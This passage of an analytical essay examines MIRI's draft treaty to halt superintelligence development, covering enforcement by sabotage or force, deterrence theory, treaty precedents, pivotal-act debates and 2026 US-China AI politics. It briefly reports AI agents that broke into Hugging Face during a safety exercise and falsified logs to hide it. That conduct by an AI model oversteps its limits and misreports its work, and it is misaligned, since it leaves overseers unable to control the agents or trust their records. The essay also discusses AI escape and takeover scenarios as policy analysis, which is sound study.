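If the chips and factories were gone, other governments would have years to negotiate, impose sanctions and, if those failed, attack a half-built factory. With monitored chips, they might have only days to choose between using force and accepting the breakout. Scher and colleagues admit that they may not have found the best balance, but they think governments with reliable inspections and the will to act could stop a rogue state even while AI infrastructure exists. In their view, a longer breakout time is not clearly worth switching off all AI chips.

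Monitored chips also sit in a limited number of declared places, which makes it easier for other governments to watch them and, if necessary, disable them.

Governments could also lengthen the breakout time without destroying anything. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut off each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries renew a licence. Countries could keep their data centres abroad, where the host could confiscate the hardware if its owner left the agreement. The draft requires none of these. Licences would have to be very short. If chips ran for 30 days after each renewal, a country that left the day after a renewal could finish half the run with 100,000 H100s, or about five such runs with a million. A kill switch would have to resist removal by a government that physically held the chips,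 and present chips are probably not secure enough for that.

### The ladder of responses

MIRI's draft sets out what governments should do about a suspected violation, in order of severity:

1. The government with the suspicion notifies the accused government, the agreement's Director-General and the Executive Council. The accused government has to acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten.
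2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Council can order a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host has to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Governments can restrict trade, assets and visas, and appeal to the UN Security Council.
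4. As a last resort, governments can take "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging the project through cyberattacks, seizing its chips and destroying its hardware by military force.

Outsiders face some of this from the start, since members already refuse to sell them AI chips.

Five days for an explanation and one for access add up to six days, even if the Council decides immediately. A million H100s could finish the run in that time. The draft therefore lets governments go straight to Protective Actions in an emergency.

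The draft also puts conditions on the use of force. A government needs credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. It must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons as soon as security permits, and stop once the threat has gone. It may not use force to change a regime or annex territory, and the Council reviews each action afterwards. Proving that a project aims at superintelligence would be very hard, so this aim is presumed whenever unauthorised development exceeds the draft's training limits.

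The draft bases all this on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so the legal argument is open to dispute. Members would agree in advance not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression, but non-members would not have agreed to this.

The procedure is much weaker against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because the Council decides by consensus and either country could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 15-member council that could order an inspection by majority vote. Scher and colleagues now prefer a smaller body because an agreement is easier to change when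 fewer governments have to consent. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could still act on its own evidence, because a Protective Action does not need the Council's prior consent. The agreement therefore relies largely on deterrence between the two sponsors.

### Deterring a nuclear-armed state

In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that countries in an international moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Scher and colleagues point to Iran and Iraq as precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used Stuxnet, a computer worm, to wreck Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iraq's failure to comply with weapons inspections led to a bombing campaign in 1998. A threat to bomb data centres in China or the United States is much harder to believe, because both have nuclear weapons and Iran and Iraq did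 not.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival powers would threaten each other's AI projects anyway. They propose turning these threats into a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that aggressively seeks sole dominance through AI must expect rivals to sabotage its project. Attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that rivals would attack to stop a project before it succeeded, rather than to retaliate.

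MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the proposal with seven conditions for successful deterrence. Nobody should be able to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the red line, and the line has to be clear and possible to monitor. The deterring state needs both the means and the will to act. The threatened harm has to outweigh the gain, and the other government has to take harms and gains into account when it decides.

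MIRI's main criticism concerns the red line. Hendrycks's example is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help, but such a fleet might advance too quickly for a foreign government to recognise it and respond. A country could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give such a fleet months to years before it produces superintelligence, and that a red line need not be precise. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the limit.

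MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI developers can restore a damaged model from its last good copy. Losing 11% of a million H100s would lengthen the six-day run by less than a day. Attackers would have to disable more than 98% of the chips to stretch the run to a year, or 84% if the project had 100,000 chips. In the war games that the MIRI author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued more slowly. These games are a small sample, but their results are consistent with the estimates above.

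Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues also object that a state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or defied it and was attacked, so it may as well defy the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defiance would leave the state worse off, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and its rivals would have good evidence of its hostile intentions.

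The RAND objection is weaker against MIRI's draft, because a country that complies keeps its chips and today's AI services, and stands to lose them if it cheats. Under general removal, it would have no chips to lose. This is a reason to accept a shorter breakout time.

Other critics worry about accidental escalation. *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that threats of sabotage make miscalculation more likely and do not lead to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, but expects it to slow AI rather than stop it permanently. If states protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

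Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor intelligence and sudden advances make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They're probably right, but this is also a good reason not to rely on threats alone. They say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification, and that the purpose of MAIM is to gain some years in which states can move to a more stable arrangement. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are sceptical of the whole approach. They question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. If governments share that doubt, they have much less reason to risk a war over a data centre.

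The credibility of a threat against a nuclear power depends heavily on how dangerous the threatening government thinks superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, a strike makes sense if it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than it increases the chance of nuclear war. Leaders who think a project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a strike would halve that chance, should accept up to five percentage points of additional nuclear risk. If they put the chance at 1%, they should accept only half a point, and a rival who knows this may well doubt that they would strike.

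MIRI recommends drawing the red line earlier, for example at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Its draft agreement, published seven months later, does roughly that. It is much easier to tell when inspectors have been expelled from a declared data centre than when AIs have begun to do research by themselves. An earlier line therefore reduces the risk of misunderstanding and gives both sides more time to back down, although an attack on a nuclear power would be no safer.

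### The nuclear and chemical precedents

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193, so nearly every government can agree to restrict a dangerous technology. The NPT generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined, withdrew and acquired them too. That is a fairly good result for nuclear weapons, but a ban on superintelligence with the same record would have failed four times.

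Inspectors have been better at finding violations than at ending them. Satellite images and documents from member states helped the IAEA uncover undeclared enrichment in Iran, and intelligence led the agency to demand a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. North Korea still tested a weapon in 2006, and sanctions did not make it give up its programme. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions, but Israel and the United States bombed its facilities in 2025. Inspections went much better when both sides wanted the treaty to work. Under START I, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, the two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years.

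The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI works best for the physical inputs. Like enriched uranium and plutonium, AI chips come from a limited number of plants that inspectors can watch. The NPT also offers its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, much as MIRI's draft lets members keep and use AI chips.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works much less well for the consequences of failure. When North Korea acquired a few bombs, other countries could still deter it from using them, but a single superintelligence might leave nobody able to respond. Inspectors would also have to supervise a technology that ordinary companies and their customers use every day, on a far larger scale than nuclear power. A thief could copy a finished model and give it to anyone with enough chips to run it, which is impossible with plutonium. The compute needed for a given AI capability has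 also fallen by two thirds every year, even on fairly cautious estimates, while the uranium needed for a bomb has not.

AI is easier in one respect. MIRI's draft asks every country to forgo superintelligence, which nobody has yet, whereas the NPT had to contain a weapon that some states already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a precedent for acting before a technology is established. The precedent is weak, because the protocol bans the use and transfer of such lasers but does not try to prevent everyone from ever testing one.

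### Leaving the agreement

MIRI's draft has no end date, but neither did the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty.

A country may leave MIRI's agreement after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A country with 100,000 H100s could complete six training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The draft therefore requires a departing country to remove its larger clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory, or make them permanently inoperable, before leaving. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties. A country that left to build superintelligence would be unlikely to give up the hardware, so this rule also depends on the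 threat of force.

In the comments on MIRI's announcement of the draft, a reader called the withdrawal terms "undercooked" and doubted that any superpower would accept them. A MIRI team member admitted to having little expertise or confidence in the particular terms, but thought leaving would not be very attractive if world leaders feared superintelligence and outsiders could not get AI chips. That seems right for most countries but less so for the United States and China, which could each make or seize many chips.

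### Conditions for lifting the limits

Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several conditions for lifting them:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and proliferation.
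- A single, globally monitored project develops the technology with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. None of the conditions has a numerical test, and the first is especially hard to judge because researchers would have to build their track record on small models.

The Executive Council decides when to lift the limits. Other members can make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote on amendments. Because the Council needs consensus, neither the United States nor China can loosen the rules alone, but either can block stricter ones. In an emergency, the Director-General can lower the training limits immediately, but only for 30 days unless the Council agrees. If one government blocked a lower limit for three years while training methods became three times as efficient each year, a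 run at the old limit would achieve as much as a run 27 times as large would have achieved at the start.

The agreement could also end because governments lose confidence in it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Governments would then end the restrictions if they came to fear a rival more than the technology, even if nobody had solved alignment.

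### Saved-up chips and ideas

Progress after a long halt could be very abrupt, because chips and ideas accumulated during the halt could make the first new training run far more powerful than the last one before the halt.

Suppose a halt lasts ten years, a production cap keeps the world's stock at 40 million H100-equivalents, and methods still improve 1.5-fold a year despite the research ban. A project that then used a tenth of the stock for 100 days could complete a run of about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 69 times the size of the largest run of 2025. Better methods would make each FLOP about 58 times as effective, for a combined jump of roughly 4,000-fold. At the pre-halt pace, with the largest runs growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, that jump would have taken about three years. The project would make it in 100 days, leaving society very little time to notice problems. The halt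 would still have delayed this level of AI by about seven years.

The Council could prevent the jump by raising the limits in steps. If it multiplied the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by ten each year, developers would need more than four years to reach a run of that size. Researchers could examine each generation of models before anyone trained the next. But every government would have to respect each step even though it had enough chips to skip several, and the advantage of cheating would grow as the technology became more valuable. Destroying the chips would make a sudden jump much less likely, though ideas would still accumulate.

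### Whether MIRI has an exit plan

Commenters on MIRI's announcement also disagreed about abrupt progress. One, who was sympathetic to a shutdown, argued that a body able to decide how fast AI develops could simply choose a slow pace later. A supporter of Plan A, the proposal to keep developing AI under American and Chinese supervision, considered the problem more serious. Such regimes had often broken down in war games this supporter had taken part in, and if that happened after a long halt, nobody would be able to choose the pace.

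The Plan A supporter mainly complained that MIRI lacks a good exit plan. The draft would slow alignment research by denying researchers more compute and smarter AIs to experiment on. The supporter also agreed only that the world *might* need to halt for decades, and thought the draft confused this with the claim that it *needs* to. If alignment proved easier than MIRI expects, faster research could end the halt much sooner.

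The participant who favoured a shutdown did not see why Plan A had more of an exit plan than MIRI's draft, which creates an international body that can change the rules once developers produce credible safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). The participant thought anything more specific would be somewhat fake, because the people making the decision will know much more than anyone does now, and added that MIRI clearly wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a lot of human enhancement. The Plan A supporter replied that once the body began approving AI development, the world would basically be back in Plan A. The remaining disagreement was about which safety cases the body should accept, and the supporter thought keeping AIs under guard could be enough.

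Another participant suggested that safety researchers who needed more compute could apply to the international body, which would ask independent experts whether the request was justified. The draft could accommodate this because it allows exceptions for safety evaluations and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. These exceptions can include training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP unless the United States or China objects. So MIRI has a procedure for ending the halt and a possible way to support the necessary research, but that research would depend on how readily two rival governments allowed exceptions.

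## Who could bring it about, and who would keep the hardware

Taking AGI hardware away from everybody else requires technical ability, political ability or a mix of the two. A commenter on an essay by Critch described the extremes: someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler who controlled the world would need no superintelligence. The realistic routes lie in between. An AI developer might act through its own AGI, which takes enormous technical ability but doesn't require anyone's consent. A leading state might deny the hardware to its rivals. A coalition led by the United States and China might put everyone's hardware under supervision, including its own, which takes fairly little new technology but a lot of agreement.

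### A developer acting through its own AGI

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that no AI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop everyone else. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes the passage, in which he looks for a use of AGI that meets three conditions:

- The AI is so weak that it is safe even if its makers have not solved alignment.
- It is strong enough to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later.
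- People cannot already do the same thing without it.

He says nobody has found such a use and there is no reason one should exist. Preventing AGI everywhere takes a lot of power, and an AI with that much power is dangerous if its goals are wrong. This argument is convincing for an AI that has to do the whole job, but much less so for one that only helps. A fairly weak AI could compare sales records or search satellite images while governments supplied the power. The third condition also excludes anything people can do today, so the argument does not apply to a treaty.

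Yudkowsky himself calls the nanomachine version "a huge alignment problem". Events in 2026 give some support to his view that strong systems are hard to control. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. OpenAI could not reliably control these agents, even though they were far too weak to destroy the world's chips.

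The project might well run out of time, too. Yudkowsky expected at best three months to two years before other actors also had AGI. An engineer who commented on Critch's essay estimated that finding a solution had been less than 1% of the work on systems they had built, and that the rest was making it function in the real world. An AGI that designed nanomachines would still need factories, custom chips and people to assemble the equipment, all of which would attract attention. A new chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks from raw materials to finished product, so if the design needed three rounds of new chips, production alone would take roughly 10 to 17 months. A superintelligence might find a faster method that needs no factories, but no one can plan on that without knowing the method.

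Sabotage by computer would avoid the factories, but it would have to reach nearly every chip. The same commenter pointed to Stuxnet and put Iran's losses at perhaps 10% of its centrifuges, which is close to MIRI's figure of 11%. Stuxnet's makers also had an easier target, because they knew exactly which machines and software they were attacking, and changing the speed of a centrifuge that spins about a thousand times a second can tear it apart.

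GPUs have no such weakness. The closest example the commenter could find was a computer game that reportedly ruined some expensive graphics cards, and the cause was a fault in less than 1% of one manufacturer's cards. Companies also keep spare chips in storage, where no worm can reach them.

If an attack destroyed 10% of 40 million H100-equivalents, 36 million would be left, enough for 2,250 projects with 16,000 each. Bringing an owner with a million below 16,000 would take 40 successful attacks, each destroying 10% of what remained, and a sensible owner would disconnect the chips after the first. The comparison with Stuxnet is somewhat unfair, because its makers may have cared more about secrecy than destruction, and an AGI might be a far better hacker. But an AGI that destroyed five times the share Stuxnet did would still leave half the world's chips working.

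Governments would also probably intervene. In the comments under the 2021 dialogue, a reader predicted that the nearest authority would arrest the team and use the AGI for its own purposes. Yudkowsky agreed that he saw no realistic political path. The least implausible option he could name was for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, to form an isolated team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. The reader doubted that a pact would help, since larger governments would put tremendous pressure on Singapore after losing so much valuable property.

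Another commenter replied that nobody would want to threaten a country whose ally can find and melt any object it chooses. Yudkowsky had made a similar point, that anyone with nanomachines able to melt GPUs could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. This ability might protect the project once the nanomachines worked, but not during the months or years of building them, when the police could raid it. It would also make an AI company more powerful than any government.

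### Critch's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Critch thinks that intending such an act does harm even if nobody carries it out. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. But he rejects the conclusion that the first developer with a safe AGI should destroy everyone else's hardware. He thinks the developer could instead show neutral, influential outsiders what its AI can do, and they would help bring in regulation.

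A company that planned to destroy its rivals' hardware would also have to hire people willing to do it. Critch expects such people to distrust other institutions and, as the company grows, each other. The company would have reason to distrust them too, because somebody who will violate other companies' property for the greater good might also leave with the AGI on a thumb drive. Departing employees would tell competitors about the plan, and the competitors would race to get AGI first. Once the company could carry out the plan, its staff would feel pressure to do so before anybody could stop them.

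Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of shutting down hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to use them. He prefers a shared process, partly because it can happen gradually instead of changing the whole world at once.

Yudkowsky replied that the shared version hides the same coercion, since somebody would still have to deal with countries that refused to have their computers monitored. Other commenters raised further problems with Critch's network of pulse emitters. A system that detects rogue AIs automatically would have to be very complicated, so it could probably be hacked. False alarms would destroy innocent people's equipment. And if a system in the United States detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, it would have to attack another country or do nothing.

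Yudkowsky is right that however many countries sign a ban, the last few would still have to be forced to comply, and a proposal that leaves this out is incomplete. But he does not show that enforcing such a ban would be as coercive as a company melting the world's GPUs. The company would coerce everybody, whereas if most governments agreed to a ban and enforced it against the few that refused, most people would have at least some say in it, through whatever influence they have on their governments.

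Critch also has the stronger argument about what companies should do now. The plan causes fear and distrust as soon as others learn of it, but it brings a benefit only if the company wins the race, solves alignment and keeps the police from intervening.

One defender of pivotal acts replied that a project that refuses to act is safer in the sense that it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may be more likely to follow if somebody else builds an unsafe AGI. The defender compared this to American regulators' restrictions on tests early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but did far more harm by limiting testing. Extra partners and procedures might likewise slow the most careful project until a careless one overtook it.

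The defender also argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should not make the subject taboo. A critic put the chance that a deliberately planned act would be the solution at 2 to 5%, and objected that the concept distracts from the combined effect of many small improvements. Even at 2%, there is a good case for letting people discuss the idea, but little case for founding a company on it.

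As a compromise, another commenter suggested that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team that finds itself able to carry one out should do so. The commenter thought the team could weigh the risk that its own AI is misaligned against the risk of waiting, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased in this calculation.

The policy can be dangerous even if the developers are unbiased. Suppose ten developers reach this point with misaligned AIs, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that its AI is safe. The chance that at least one acts on the mistake is about 40%. A single team's mistake would affect everyone, which is a strong reason to require others' consent before any team acts.

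MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, now proposes a draft agreement that takes something from both sides. Many states would share the work, as Critch wanted, but the draft is also open about coercion and specifies when governments may sabotage or bomb a data centre.

### One leading state denying hardware to the rest

The United States is the only country that could seriously attempt this by itself. Most of the world's AI chips are on its territory, and American companies design most of them. It could also pressure the allies that make the chips and lithography machines, and smaller countries that depend on American technology.

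If the United States brought every country except China under its control, China would still have roughly 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for 250 projects with 16,000 each. Export controls can slow the growth of this stock but cannot remove existing chips. If China received no new chips, stopped making its own, and lost half of its remaining chips to failure every three years, the stock would take about 24 years to shrink to 16,000.

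American advocates of export controls usually want to stay ahead of China, a much more modest aim than burning all GPUs. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei named geopolitics as one of five policy areas that AI forces governments to rethink. According to Ojha's summary in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to coordinate chip access, export controls, safety standards and the defensive use of AI. He expects advanced AI to bring economic, military, scientific, intelligence and diplomatic power.

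That expectation gives democracies a good reason to want the lead, and China a good reason not to concede it. If China accepted sole possession by the United States, it would give up a source of nearly every kind of national power and receive only a promise that the United States would behave well. China could not be sure of becoming safer, because the United States might still build a misaligned AGI.

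China also has some reason to think it doesn't have to give in. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Amodei has estimated that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

A lead this short adds little safety. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. If every American company did the same, the country would use up between 12 and 23% of its lead. A state that was the only one with the hardware could wait for years, but the United States could become that state only through a treaty with China or by attacking the data centres of a nuclear power. A leading state acting alone can therefore gain months for safety research, and perhaps a few years if its controls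 become much tighter, but it cannot bring about the world described by "burning all GPUs".

### How a coalition would govern itself

Scher and colleagues put the United States and China at the head of their coalition because they are superpowers and most leading AI developers are there. Their vetoes in the Executive Council make political sense, since a superpower would be unlikely to join a body that could outvote it on its own security. The draft also allows each to gather its own intelligence on the other, so neither has to rely entirely on international inspectors.

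The Council could later admit other states with a lot of power or leverage over AI. The Netherlands might qualify because of ASML, and Japan and South Korea because of their chip industries. But each new member with a veto would make decisions harder. If each member had an independent 10% chance of blocking a necessary change, it would pass 81% of the time with two members and 35% of the time with ten. A small Council makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, though nearly 200 countries would have to follow rules they had no vote on.

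Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join anyway, partly because of American and Chinese influence and partly because members would get security and access to AI for permitted uses. Sanctions could persuade the rest. This seems realistic for small countries without an AI industry. France and India might object more strongly to Washington and Beijing permanently controlling their computing.

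Taiwan would be in the weakest position relative to its importance, since it would probably take part only through a special inspection agreement. If the draft's rules on chipmaking equipment applied there, TSMC could not buy a new lithography machine without Beijing's consent. Taiwan's government would surely demand strong American guarantees in return for giving a country that claims its territory a veto over its most important industry.

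Both sponsors would also lose something. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that inspections could leak sensitive information. China would give up the chance to overtake it. China seems to get the better deal, since it is behind, but it would have to accept a freeze that left it with far fewer chips and factories.

Since neither government is ready for this, Scher and colleagues suggest reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build trust. Most arms-control agreements came about this way, but slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I on and off for nine years. If training methods became three times as efficient every year during such a negotiation, limits proposed at the beginning would be far too high by the time anyone signed them, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then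 achieve as much as one of 2 × 10²⁸ did at the beginning.

### The politics of 2026

More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked for a six-month pause in 2023, and tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 against developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. The heads of leading AI companies joined the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, after several incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

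Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing AI enough for safety work to keep up. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warned that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be even harder to achieve than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

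When President Trump met Xi Jinping at the White House later that month, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these measures limits how many chips a company may own or how large a model it may train.

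The meeting with Xi also produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the name does not mean the dialogue is about systems smarter than humans. The Chinese government's announcement refers only to AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

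Even a modest incident channel takes some preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Technical staff would have to run the system. The channel would be a step toward MIRI's staged plan, which begins with roughly this kind of transparency, but a country can report an accident without revealing where its chips are. McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

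In early October more than two dozen researchers proposed a different kind of pause. In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained how it would work:

1. Factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models.
2. They make "inference-only" chips instead, which lack certain operations that training needs.
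3. People continue to use existing models on these chips, and manufacturers could restrict the chips to approved models.
4. The pause in training lasts for perhaps ten years.

This could make a coalition's work much easier, because inspectors would not have to watch the new chips nearly as closely. A country that left the agreement would also gain less from seizing them. But manufacturers had probably already sold 40 million H100-equivalents, and inspectors would still have to find and monitor those until they wore out.

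It is also unclear how well separating training chips from inference-only chips would limit training. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation goes to generating attempts, which is inference. Unless the inference-only chips ran only approved models, a hidden project could use them to generate attempts and save its scarce training chips for the updates. Nautilus reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government has so far been willing to slow AI through regulation, so the proposal has the same political problem as MIRI's.

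The two governments continued to talk in November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he warned against illusions about their differences. Afterwards he announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement is useful, but it restricts how armed forces use AI and does not stop anyone from building more powerful systems. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

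On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, this time calling for federal law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wants companies to assess the risks before each training run, and regulators to be able to ban the release of models that are too dangerous. Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pre-training, while smaller research projects continue. The company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

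Amodei also wants to limit how quickly AI systems can help build their successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post that quotes parts of the essay, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to work on the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research. Even a 90-day wait would allow up to four generations of models a year, so the rule would prevent a sudden runaway but not the arrival of AGI.

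A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Their proposal is based on the assumption that somebody will build a superintelligence, which MIRI's draft is meant to prevent. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

Critch expected outsiders to support regulation once they saw what dangerous AI could do. The incidents of 2026 were such a demonstration, and by early December they had led to a hotline, a voluntary accord and proposals for laws. Governments have moved in the direction he predicted, but slowly, and nobody in power has proposed taking anyone's chips away. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises readers, in the second half of its title, not to count the two leaders out. That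 seems fair, since they met three times in 2026 and catastrophic risk had reached the top of their agenda by September. A worse incident could change their minds quickly, though it might also convince each of them that the other must not get ahead.

### Sole possession and unchecked power

The only holder of the hardware for AGI would decide what everyone else could do with AI. With an obedient AGI, that holder could also do scientific, military and administrative work that no competitor could match. Elections and courts might restrain a democratic government for a while, but they would not restrain a company. Those restraints depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse orders, and a government with enough AIs would need far fewer such people.

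Readers of *AGI Ruin* disagreed about whether to accept this. One, normally a hardline libertarian, was willing to go "full Orwellian" on AI because survival seemed worth the loss of some GPUs. Another feared a stable totalitarian regime and preferred to bet that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. A third thought an AGI would be a gentler ruler than any human government, since it wouldn't need prisons or executions to stop people from building a rival. Its rule might be less violent, but nobody could overthrow it, whereas people can sometimes overthrow a government that relies on fear.

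### The surveillance that joint supervision needs

Joint supervision gives governments new powers, though it gives nobody an obedient AGI. Governments would know where every large group of chips is and what it is computing, and they would monitor tens of thousands of researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the central control of AI infrastructure. A ruler could more easily deny AI to political opponents because most of the country's chips would be in a few supervised buildings.

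How intrusive this becomes depends mainly on algorithmic progress. As training needs less hardware, the registration limit would fall, and inspectors would eventually have to enter ordinary households. Restricting research on algorithms therefore protects most people's privacy but reduces that of researchers.

Inference-only chips would need less surveillance, but somebody would have to decide which models they may run. A government with that power could approve only models whose output matches its views, and its citizens would have no other hardware.

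Amodei's much milder proposal has already met a similar objection. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also thinks that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. He has a commercial interest in light regulation, but his question about who controls the officials is fair, and it matters more for an agreement that could last decades. MIRI's two vetoes only partly address this problem. They prevent either sponsor from using the international body against the other, but they don't prevent a sponsor from abusing its own new powers at home.

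### Whether unrestricted development is worse

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of tyranny. They think that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight and few ways to stop them from ruling permanently. Their agreement would prevent this and give societies time to build better institutions.

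The reply is strong against anyone who objects to the agreement but would let the race continue. Tracking chips gives a government much less power than owning a superintelligence would, and citizens can repeal a surveillance law more easily than they can remove a ruler who no longer needs them. The agreement also changes less than it might seem, because a handful of companies already hold most of the world's AI computing capacity.

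But the reply assumes that somebody solves alignment, which Scher and colleagues themselves think is unlikely soon. If the first superintelligence is misaligned, it will not obey the one to ten people either. The more one agrees with MIRI about alignment, the less the danger of a human dictator with a superintelligence supports the agreement, and the more the case for it rests on preventing extinction.

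An example with invented numbers shows how close the two risks could be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company builds an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, and a 50% chance that its owners then seize permanent power. The risk of tyranny without the agreement is 5%. If the agreement's surveillance had a 0.2% chance each year of leading to a lasting dictatorship, the risk over thirty years would be almost 6%. If the chance of alignment were 50% instead of 10%, the risk without the agreement would be 25%, and MIRI's reply would easily succeed.

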